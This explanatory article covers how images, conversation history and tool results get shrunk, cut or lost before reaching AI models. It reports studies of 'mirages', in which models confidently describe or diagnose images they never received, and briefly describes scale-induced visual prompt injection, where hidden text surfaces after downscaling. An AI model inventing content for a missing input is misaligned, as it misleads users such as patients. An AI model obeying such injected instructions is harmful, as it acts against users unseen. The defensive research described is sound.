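When Anthropic published its advice on clicks in May 2026, its service shrank oversized screenshots without notice. According to its current documentation, the service now rejects an oversized screenshot that an agent returns through Anthropic's own tools for computer and browser use. For other images, developers get an error only if they add the setting `"oversized_image": "error"` to each one. They can then send a crop, or shrink the rejected image to the exact size given in the error message so that they know the right scale for coordinates. Anthropic's token-counting service runs the same check on images embedded in the request, without running the model.

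The setting does not cover the pages of a PDF, which the service turns into images at sizes the developer does not control. The setting also checks only the file that Anthropic receives. If a chat app has already shrunk the user's photo to save bandwidth, the shrunken file still passes the check.

Rejecting images is useful only if the agent's software handles the rejection. In Vohra and Xu's test, Sol lost 215 questions because OpenAI rejected the images, and using tiles recovered most of those questions. An agent without such a fallback would fail, but its user would at least know that it had not read the photo.

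An image accepted early in a conversation can also cause an error later. Anthropic's service accepts images up to 8,000 pixels on a side, but applies a stricter limit once a request contains more than 20 images, including those from earlier turns.

### Blur and noise tests

Shrinking an image also weakens the blur and noise that researchers add to test a model's robustness. If software shrinks an image tenfold on each side by averaging pixels, each new pixel combines about 100 old ones. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel then falls to a tenth of its strength (1/√100), and a blur five pixels wide covers only half a pixel.

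Resizing helps to explain why blur and noise on full-size pictures barely affected three models in *Believing Is Seeing*. For each model, the researchers calculated a statistical weight that measures how strongly an image's clarity influences whether the model answers from the image. The weights were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 when they damaged the full-size picture, and 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they applied the same levels of damage after resizing. Two other models that limit image size in different ways showed the same pattern.

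Benchmarks do not always account for this shrinking. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) adds noise and black areas to pictures before each model's standard preprocessing, at the same strengths for all models. Blacking out the top half of a picture has the same effect at any size, but moderate noise may reach one model almost intact and another greatly weakened. How damaged a picture looks is also a poor guide to how much the damage affects a model. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a mild frosted-glass blur lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a drastic reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6.

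A robustness test should save the image the model receives after any resizing and state the level of damage, such as the width of a blur, in that image's pixels. Commercial services do not return that image, but a tester can shrink the picture to fit the service's limits before adding the blur, so the service should not need to resize it.

### Text that appears only after shrinking

Shrinking can also reveal text that a person did not see in the original. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that models could read some text only after heavy shrinking, and that the effect faded quickly with less shrinking. An attacker could use such text to give an agent instructions without the user's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that compares an image at several sizes. A simpler defence is to show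 users the resized image before the agent acts on it. This would also let the owner of the drone photo see that the car has become a smudge.

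## Questions about images that never arrived

If an image upload fails and the wrapper sends the question anyway, the model has only the text, whereas a shrunken photo would still let it describe most of the scene. Suppose someone photographs a mole, asks a health app whether it looks dangerous, and loses the connection halfway through the upload. The useful reply would be that no photo arrived. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models of early 2026 often described the missing picture instead.

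They call a reply a *mirage* if it describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is assuming anything. In a mirage, the model invents the whole image rather than adding false details to a real one, as it does in an ordinary hallucination.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues compiled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent the questions to AI models without any pictures or extra instructions. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged more than 60% for every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

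The replies were often very specific. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with anatomical details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342.

Text that a wrapper adds can make mirages more common. Developers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence because this improves answers about real images, but with such an instruction, most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, but adding this line removed the difference. A wrapper that writes the number of attachments into the prompt before the upload has finished could therefore make a mirage more likely.

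### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, each time stating that it had one attachment, but they never attached anything.

"Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. Melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often, so the user whose mole photo failed to upload could receive an urgent cancer warning. But in Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a missing chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality, which could falsely reassure someone who was ill.

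### Newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts. OpenAI's older o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 exceeded 60% on Phantom-0, so a low rate with one set of questions and settings does not guarantee a low rate with another.

More recent results vary just as widely. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and sent the text to 28 models, several of them released since mid-2026. The models withheld an answer and gave the missing image as the reason in 9.2% of 31,248 cases.

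| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's models improved quickly from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which withheld an answer for this reason only 15.0% of the time. The rate for Google's models did not improve. It was 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

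The other 90.8% of cases were not all mirages. The prompt asked for an answer, and a guess counted as one even if it came with a warning about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues would not have counted such a guess as a mirage. Some questions also contained enough text for a reasonable guess. The Claude figures are especially hard to interpret because those models sometimes refused or returned nothing, often due to safety filters. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 500 questions even when it had the images, and an empty reply does not count as noticing that an image is missing.

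Asking a model whether it has everything it needs is not a reliable check either. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model was asked to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, but received only one of the two. It also had to say whether this was enough and what it would answer with both. The researchers then supplied the missing part and compared the answers.

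On the film task, the missing part changed a median of 70.1% of answers. Across all four tasks, the median rate of change the models predicted never exceeded 9.6%. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counted adding a single genre as a changed answer. The prompt also mentioned that repeating the same answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. Without that reminder, two models predicted changes more often on the film task, and the median rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings, changes were still more common than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

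### Why accuracy does not reveal a missing image

A model can keep most of its benchmark accuracy even if the wrapper drops every image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six well-known benchmarks without any images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

Some of that accuracy is luck. The test questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, all have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Models can also use clues in the question, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and may have seen some benchmark questions during training. Han and colleagues had removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from the text alone, but without the images, the 28 models together still gave 59% as many correct answers as they did with them.

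If only some images go missing, the effect is even smaller. Suppose a service answers 80% of questions correctly when the images arrive and 60% when they do not. If the wrapper loses one image in ten, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. A team could easily attribute the two-point drop to a change in the questions users ask.

A model can score higher on accuracy despite being less likely to mention that an image is missing. Without images, Gemini 4 Argon scored 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 19.9%, although their scores were almost equal with images. Astra did not answer nearly half of the questions because the image was missing, and each of these was marked wrong.

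Asadi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, its accuracy was lower with this notice than without it in 23 of 30 categories and higher in five. They suggest that when a model behaves as if an image were present, it uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internal activity to confirm this. A team that judges its wrapper by accuracy alone would see a notice about missing images as a change for the worse.

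### Checking the image before the answer

One response is to test whether the image fits the question and withhold the answer if it does not. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check from CLIP, an existing model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a text that match.

At each of CLIP's layers, the check compares every patch of the image with the question and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, the match should improve in the later layers. The check combines four measurements into one score:

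score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final match compares the whole image with the question, and the late match averages the patch scores in the second half of the layers. The gain is the increase from the first half to the second, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the score is too low, the model is not allowed to answer.

Miah and colleagues tested the check on 19,004 question-image pairs. A quarter had the right image, a quarter a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), a quarter an image of a different kind, and a quarter a black image. They define the mirage rate as the share of all pairs that the system answers when it should not, so a system that always answered would score 75%. Without the check, GPT-5.4 scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.3%. The check alone cut the rate to 7.5%, so it still let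 through one faulty image in ten.

The check also rejects many sound images. It classified 83.5% of all cases correctly and wrongly let 7.5% through, and the remaining 9% were other errors. It identifies black images almost perfectly, so most of these other errors were probably sound images that it rejected. Sound images made up a quarter of the test, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 9 / 25 = 36%. At these error rates, in a service where 100 of 10,000 images were faulty, the check would stop about 90 of the faulty images and as many as 3,560 sound ones.

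Miah and colleagues also combined the check with simple pixel statistics and the model's judgement of whether the image fitted the question. With Claude Opus 4.8, this lowered the mirage rate to 6.2%, with a false alarm rate of at most about 22%. The extra processing added 174 milliseconds to an answer that took about 2.7 seconds.

The layer-by-layer comparison may not be necessary. The final match from a newer model, SigLIP, separated right images from faulty ones better on its own, scoring 0.908 compared with 0.880 (chance is 0.5). The original check did no better than chance, scoring 0.497, on one set of chest X-rays when the wrong image was another chest X-ray.

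### Reading the model's internal activity

A model can also receive an image and ignore it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image a mirage if it agreed with the answer given without it and used similar words, and sound if the model wrote that it could not answer without the image.

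They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict this label from a model's internal activity. To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, they used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times, then paired versions of the same question that had received different labels. On radiology questions, basic probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. On two other benchmarks, the Qwen probes reached only 57% to 58%.

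Probes that compared the activity with and without the image did much better, scoring 96% to 97% on the radiology questions and 71% to 91% on the other two benchmarks. But they need a second run of the model for every question. They may also have an easier task, because the labels depend on what the model wrote in the run without the image.

The labels are also uncertain, because a model may examine an X-ray properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from an imagined picture and others from the wording of the question. Using the probes requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a hosted service don't have.

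### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct answers. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, the difference in loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

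H is the uncertainty about the answer, so the difference I is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" for 90% of images. A model that ignores the images then loses at most 0.47 bits, the full uncertainty about the answer. If both answers were equally common, it could lose a full bit. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the answer is easy to guess without it. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

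Ahmed and colleagues first trained the part of the model that connects images to language to pick out the right image for a question from five candidates. They then showed the model 3,000 questions, each paired separately with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. The model should have declined to answer with any of the last three. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 new questions, averaged over four training runs.

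| Image | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. Across 15 runs with ten models, mirages fell from 45–88% of the faulty cases to 3–18%. The run with the lowest mirage rate, on InternVL3-8B, also refused to answer for 44.3% of the correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The automatic judge tended to report more mirages than human reviewers did, so the true mirage rates are probably lower.

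Training also made the model less sensitive to prompt wording. An instruction to answer directly raised the untrained model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The model mostly learned to decline the kinds of faulty image it had seen in training. After training with correct and black images, it no longer produced mirages on black images, but still produced them on 91.6% of wrong images. After training to refuse unanswerable questions about intact images, it still had a mirage rate of 77.3%. When an image is missing altogether, the model receives no image tokens. Neither the training nor the main tests covered that case, so the results do not show what a trained model would do after a failed upload.

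A check placed in front of the untrained model prevented mirages about as well as training did. A check using SigLIP cut the mirage rate to 6.0% and wrongly refused 25.8% of the questions with the right image. One of the trained models also reached 6.0% and wrongly refused 29.2%. But that model answered 45.4% of the questions with the right image correctly, compared with 38.4% for the untrained model with the check. The untrained model alone answered 55.2% correctly, so both methods reduced the number of correct answers.

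### Counting the images

The app can detect a failed upload without any of these methods. It can record how many images the user attached, count the images in the request just before sending it, and, if the numbers differ, stop and ask the user to attach the photo again. This check needs no AI model and takes almost no time.

The token count that reveals image shrinking on Claude can also reveal a missing photo. If the service reports only 40 tokens for a question with a large photo, the photo did not reach the model. A count made in the app cannot show this, because the image may be lost after the app counts it.

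| What reaches the model | Image count | Check by Miah and colleagues | Training by Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Catches it | Not tested | Not tested |
| The first of several images, without the rest | Catches it | Misses it | Not tested |
| A black image | Misses it | Almost always catches it | Model almost always declines |
| An image of a different kind | Misses it | Usually catches it | Model usually declines |
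| Another patient's chest X-ray | Misses it | Can be no better than chance | Model often answers |

The count also detects partial losses. The check by Miah and colleagues examined only the first image when a question came with several, so it would not detect that the others were missing.

The expected number of images has to depend on the file type, for example one per page for a PDF. A Word file with diagrams should produce a mismatch, because the diagrams never reach Claude.

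The wrapper's software should compare the number of images the user attached with the number that arrived, rather than leaving that comparison to the prompt. If no images arrived, a prompt that states how many were attached repeats the condition that made mirages more common in Phantom-0. If the wrapper tells the model anything about images, it should give the number that arrived.

Counting the images sent and received cannot detect an all-black image, but a basic pixel check can, because every pixel has the same value. A scan from the wrong patient is harder to detect. The question "Is there any sign of pneumonia?" fits any chest X-ray, so comparing it with the image cannot reveal whose scan it is. The wrapper would have to check that the patient number stored with the scan matches the one in the request before sending the image to the model.

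## Conversation history dropped by Ollama and Claude Code

Text, like images, can go missing from a request. Long conversations are especially at risk because they eventually outgrow the context window. Ollama, a widely used program for running language models on one's own computer, has mostly used a fixed rule to shorten prompts that are too long. In March and April 2026, a bug caused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to lose parts of its conversation history. Both programs kept producing answers without showing the user an error.

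### What Ollama keeps and drops

Ollama sets aside memory for a context window when it loads a model. A larger window takes more memory, so the default can be much smaller than the model supports. *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, by giocomai, describes the effect of this default on mall, an R package that applies language models to tables of text. The default was 2,048 tokens at the time.

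giocomai quotes a line from Ollama's server log about a prompt of 8,923 tokens. The line gives the limit as 2,048 and a "keep" value of 5. Ollama keeps that many tokens from the start of the prompt and fills the rest of the window from the end:

kept = 5 + 2,043 = 2,048 tokens

dropped = 8,923 − 2,048 = 6,875 tokens, or 77%

The model received the first five tokens and then everything from the 6,881st onward. The only notice was the line in Ollama's log, which people who use mall have little reason to read because Ollama runs as a separate program.

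The position of a cut can matter more than its size. giocomai asked mall to extract keywords about electricity from a long text and got a summary, apparently because the cut had removed the request. In another test, the question came after the text and asked for the text's first ten words. The cut removed those words but left the question, and the model answered wrongly. It answered correctly with a larger context window. *Odd response dependent on file size* (2024) describes a model that seemed to ignore its instruction. The prompt had lost only 342 of its 2,390 tokens (14%), but the user concluded that the instruction was among them.

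When an app sends a list of messages, Ollama first drops those that do not fit, but always keeps the system messages and the latest message, according to a comment in its source code. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, adds that Ollama drops the oldest messages first and logs this only at debug level, which is off by default. A long chat could therefore lose its beginning with even less notice than a long document.

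The lost messages may include an agent's record of its own work. *Any way to set larger context length when using Ollama models?* describes a team of AutoGen agents that sometimes tried to repeat tasks it had already completed, though no error appeared. The user suspected truncation because the model's memory use suggested a context window of 2,048 tokens.

### Larger windows and later warnings

Ollama has since raised its default several times.

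| Ollama version | Default context window |
|---|---|
| Before 0.6.7 | 2,048 tokens |
| From 0.6.7 | 4,096 tokens |
| From 0.15.5, less than 24 GiB of graphics memory | 4,096 tokens |
| From 0.15.5, 24 to 48 GiB | 32,768 tokens |
| From 0.15.5, 48 GiB or more | 262,144 tokens |

The first increase, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, appears in *ollama*, a change to the code editor Zed, which still used the old figure more than a month after Ollama's change. The sizes for different amounts of memory come from the release notes in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*.

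Under the latest of these rules, the 8,923-token prompt would fit on a machine with 24 GiB of graphics memory. On a smaller machine, it would still exceed the window by 4,827 tokens, or 54% of the prompt. A developer with a powerful workstation might therefore never see a fault that affects every user with an ordinary laptop.

Ollama's *Context length* recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, coding tools and web search, almost sixteen times the smallest default. Ollama's *FAQ* still listed 4,096 tokens as the default for everyone after the rule for setting the default had changed.

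Users who know about the limit can still have trouble changing it. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user had set 8,192 tokens in RagFlow, a program for answering questions about documents. An automated reply said that RagFlow's setting does not change Ollama's window. In *How to increase Ollama context length*, Curiositry (2026) found that a model for reading text in images produced empty output with a window of 4,096 tokens and text with errors at 10,240. Because Ollama gave no warning, Curiositry could not tell whether the window size caused the remaining errors.

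Ollama's API now lets developers choose whether the server shortens a chat that is too long. It also has a debugging option that returns the assembled prompt without running the model. Developers can compare this prompt with the original messages, but the comparison won't reveal a cut that happens later, when the model runs.

Ollama has also begun to return errors in more cases. PulseAugur's *Ollama Releases v0.30.9 with Architecture Support and Bug Fixes*, an automated summary, lists a new error check for messages that exceed the context window. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), version 0.40.16, released on November 9, 2026, no longer silently truncates input by default in one interface. That interface follows OpenAI's format, so before the change an app could send the same oversized request to both services and get an error from OpenAI, while Ollama answered using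 only part of the text. The release note does not mention Ollama's other interfaces.

### Errors in place of a cut

Docker Model Runner, another program for running models locally, can return an error for an oversized request. In Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* (2026), a request of 8,860 tokens fails because the context window holds 8,192. The error includes both numbers in separate fields, so an app can calculate that it must remove at least 668 tokens, plus enough to leave room for the answer.

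Errors also interrupt people's work. *Unexpected 200k Token Limit Error (Ultra Tier)* (2026) quotes an agent's error about a prompt of 201,206 tokens, 0.6% over the 200,000-token limit. The user, who was working on long assembly programs, complained of severe disruption. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a compromise that developers can turn on. The service drops the least relevant documents first, never drops the last few messages, and returns an error if what remains is still too long.

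After an error, the developer has to decide what to cut, and their solution may remove more than Ollama would have. In Docker's post, a second, smaller model summarises the old messages. In the example there, the summary shrinks the history from 4,886 tokens to 153 and replaces the program code with a few sentences about it. The app then gives the summary to the main model as one of the assistant's own messages. The summary happens to begin with words that identify it as a summary, which gives the main model a clue that the full conversation is missing.

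Other products notify the user. *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation* quotes a notice that the server removed the start of a conversation because it had grown too large. The notice does not identify the removed content. One user started a new conversation and asked the agent to search the old one, which works only if the product keeps the original history after removing it from the prompt.

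### A one-time clearing that repeated on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's written reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can read on later turns why it made its edits and tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change on March 26, 2026 that should have removed old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

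Anthropic left out old reasoning to reduce cost and delay. Its service caches its processing of a prompt so that the next request can reuse it. After a period of inactivity, the service deletes the stored work. The next request is then a *cache miss*, so the service must process the prompt again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user with 900,000 tokens of context returned after an hour, the next message alone would consume a significant share of the user's allowance. Since that request would miss the cache anyway, Anthropic could make it cheaper by leaving out old reasoning.

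Claude Code did this by instructing the service to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. It should have sent this instruction once, but because of the bug, it sent it with every request for the rest of the session.

Suppose a session has ten blocks of reasoning when the user goes to lunch, and each later turn adds one. The first request after lunch should include only the tenth block, and new reasoning should then build up again. With the bug, the second request included only the eleventh block and the third only the twelfth.

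Claude could also lose reasoning from its current task. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and removed the current turn's reasoning as well. For example, Claude might decide to rename a function in twelve files and have finished six when the user asks for a change to the documentation. The history would still contain the six edits, but not the plan to rename the function in all twelve files.

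Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reported that their usage limits ran out faster than expected, which Anthropic attributes to extra cache misses. A cache can reuse an earlier prompt only up to the first point where the new one differs, so each time Claude Code removed a block of reasoning, the service had to process the text after that point again. The change therefore probably used up users' allowance faster, although Anthropic had made it partly to save that allowance.

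### Why reviews and tests missed it

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Removing old reasoning was the correct behaviour on the first request after the idle hour, so a test could catch the bug only if it continued to later requests.

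The corner case was common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open Claude Code sessions on his computer, after recently closing dozens more. He often leaves sessions idle for an hour, a day or longer, and estimates that he spends more time in these old sessions than in new ones.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

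User complaints did not point clearly to the bug either. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks, on March 4 and restored it on April 7, so this change overlapped with the bug for 12 of the bug's 15 days. On April 16, six days after fixing the bug, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and withdrew it on April 20. Neither change removed anything from the conversation, but both made the answers worse, so users reported different symptoms at different times.

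In an audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These results fit the complaints, but they do not show how much of the decline came from missing reasoning and how much from the lower effort setting.

### Finding the bug in the code

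During the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

This tested whether a model could find a fault in source code, not whether it could notice that its own reasoning had disappeared. Opus 4.7 could read the program's code, including the rules for clearing reasoning. The models affected by the bug, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, had only the shortened history. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after fixing the bug, so it never ran with the bug in the public product.

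This was also a single test, run on changes that engineers already knew were faulty, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. The test suggests that a reviewer needs complete input, because the bug involved Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so Anthropic is adding support for more repositories to its code reviewer.

### Token counts, cache misses and complaints

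Ollama's truncation is easier to investigate than the Claude Code bug because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the session. Anyone can send Ollama the same long prompt twice and change only the window size, as giocomai did. In *Long prompts and/or system prompts being clipped or ignored when using chat_ollama*, mark-andrews (2025) found a similar problem when long prompts failed through Ollama but not through OpenAI. To reproduce the Claude Code bug, engineers needed an idle session, several more turns and a version in which the display change did not hide it.

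| Signal | Ollama | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Stops rising as prompts get longer | Can keep rising, but by too little |
| Cache misses | Not reported | Continue after the session becomes active again |
| User reports | Missing instructions, repeated tasks | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits that run out early |

With each answer, Ollama returns the number of prompt tokens it processed. In giocomai's test, this count stopped at 2,048, which exposed the cut without access to the server log. Checking whether the count equals the limit would not always work. In *Inconsistent prompt_eval_count for Large Prompts in Ollama Python Library*, surajyadav91 (2024) reported a count of 1,026 for large prompts of very different lengths. A count that stays the same while prompts grow is suspicious whatever its value.

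In Claude Code, the token count could have kept rising even as the bug removed reasoning. Suppose a request has 100,000 tokens, including a 3,000-token block of reasoning. Claude then writes 2,000 tokens of new reasoning and a 1,000-token tool call, and the tool returns 4,000 tokens. The next request should have 107,000 tokens, but if the bug removes the old block, it has 104,000. Because the request still grew, detecting the loss would require comparing its size with the expected size, not just checking whether it shrank.

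Cache misses were probably the clearest technical sign of the Claude Code bug. One miss after an idle hour is normal, but an active session should mostly reuse its earlier processing. A monitor that compared sessions before and after an idle hour could have shown that the misses continued. Token counts and cache records would also let engineers investigate without reading users' conversations.

Anthropic found the bug through user reports, and it credits the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Such reports depend on someone watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, writing about a different Claude Code problem, warned that a drop in quality in an automated pipeline may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

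### Whether models notice gaps in their own history

These cases provide little evidence. Anthropic's account includes no example of Claude remarking that its reasoning was missing, but Anthropic does not describe asking it either. Claude also had little reason to suspect a fault, because its edits and tool calls were still there. A history without old reasoning can also be normal, since the service lets developers clear it deliberately.

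giocomai's test left a more obvious trace, since almost the entire beginning of the text was gone. The model still gave an answer to the question about the first ten words, and the answer was wrong. That model, Llama 3.2, is small and old, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

According to *Truncating warnings*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool stored an instruction for the model to give a warning if truncation began, but soon found that it did not work. When asked why, Gemini replied that the system replaces old history with a summary and adds a hidden message about the change. This is weak evidence, because a model may invent a description of its own wrapper. If the description was correct, Gemini did not need to detect the gap, because the hidden message reported it, yet the user still received no warning.

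## Agent frameworks that cut or reshape tool results

An agent's history contains tool results as well as messages. A database lookup or test run can return thousands of lines, so the *agent framework*, the software that runs the model's tool calls and passes back the results, often shortens or reformats them.

Many frameworks access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's software calls them. The standard defines the messages between server and client but does not specify what the client shows the model. A result can therefore reach the client intact but lose content before the model receives it.

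### One result, several versions

Suppose the agent from the boiler example looks up pumps in a parts database, and the server returns this result:

| Part of the result | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | "Two pumps fit this boiler. Prices exclude tax." |
| Structured data | P-100, £89, out of stock; P-200, £104, in stock |
| Resource link | The name, address and file type of a data sheet |
| Error flag | False |

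The client survey in *Structured Content vs Content* examined the code of 18 open-source projects in June 2026. It counted Microsoft's Agent Framework as two clients because the Python version forwards only the text of a tool result, while the .NET version forwards both the text and the structured data. Of the 19 clients, ten forward only the text, so the model would learn that two pumps fit but not which ones. Four forward only the structured data, so the model would get the prices without the warning about tax. The other five forward both.

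The standard recommends that servers also copy structured data into the text, which would protect users of text-only clients. But a client that forwards both gives the model the same data twice, which adds a lot of input for a table of 250 rows. Only three of the 22 servers in *Structured Content vs Content* sent structured data, and one of them put only a summary in the text, so losses like the one in the pump example were probably uncommon with popular servers at the time.

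### The four-framework test

Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 fixed tool results through four Python frameworks. These were OpenAI Agents, LangChain's MCP adapters, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft's Agent Framework. No model took part. Patodiya compared the result at up to five points:

| Point | What it contains | Frameworks that expose it |
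|---|---|---|
| Original message | The server's result | All |
| Decoded message | The object that the official MCP client creates | LangChain, OpenAI |
| Application's copy | What the developer's own code can read | All |
| Model's copy | What the framework prepares for a model | All |
| Provider request | What the framework would send to the company hosting the model | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

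If a value is present in the application's copy but missing from the model's copy, the loss lies between those two points.

Patodiya wrote requirements for a program that uses the result, rather than comparing byte by byte, which would also flag harmless format changes. Of the 18 results, 14 tested the main requirements and four served as extra checks. Among the 14, four tested whether structured data kept its own field, value and type, two tested whether success or failure remained explicit, and eight tested whether files, links, images and audio kept their content, order and descriptions.

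Patodiya counted 13 divergences, cases where one framework met a requirement that another failed at the same point. Four involved structured data, two involved error status and seven involved files and media. Only a plain-text result passed everywhere. Google ADK met every main requirement at every point observed.

| Framework | Structured data kept in the model's copy | Files and media kept in the model's copy |
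|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| LangChain | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Microsoft | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| OpenAI | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

OpenAI's framework kept the error status in the application's copy of a tool result but not in the model's copy, so a model would have to infer from the text that a call had failed. This is easy if the text reads "Invalid departure date", but harder if a failed search returns an empty list.

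A model would probably lose less than the low scores suggest. Microsoft's framework scored zero on structured data because it converted the data to JSON text, a common format that models can read. OpenAI's framework failed seven of the eight file and media cases, six of them only because it added empty values for optional fields that the server had left out. Treating empty fields as missing raises its score from one to seven out of eight. Google's perfect score may partly reflect requirements that favour a format close to the original message.

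In one of the extra checks, the structured data contained the decision "deny" while the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, a program reading the model's copy got "allow", but an optional setting changed this to "deny". LangChain's equivalent setting passed on both values, so a program could detect the conflict. No agent acted on either decision, but the example shows how choosing one form of a result can reverse its meaning.

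Recovering structured data from text also has risks. Patodiya compared two ways of reading the results at 96 points. A program that read only the dedicated field got the correct data, or correctly found none, 49 times. It returned no wrong values, but it returned two values for fields that the server had left out. A program that also searched the text for JSON was correct 74 times, but it returned five wrong values and nine values for fields that the server had left out.

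Checking whether a message is valid would not catch these changes. In a development test with 36 altered but valid messages, such a check detected none. Patodiya's checker initially missed one of 12 planted faults, a swap of text between two files. The corrected version found all 12 faults in a new set, and the correction raised the number of divergences from 11 to 13.

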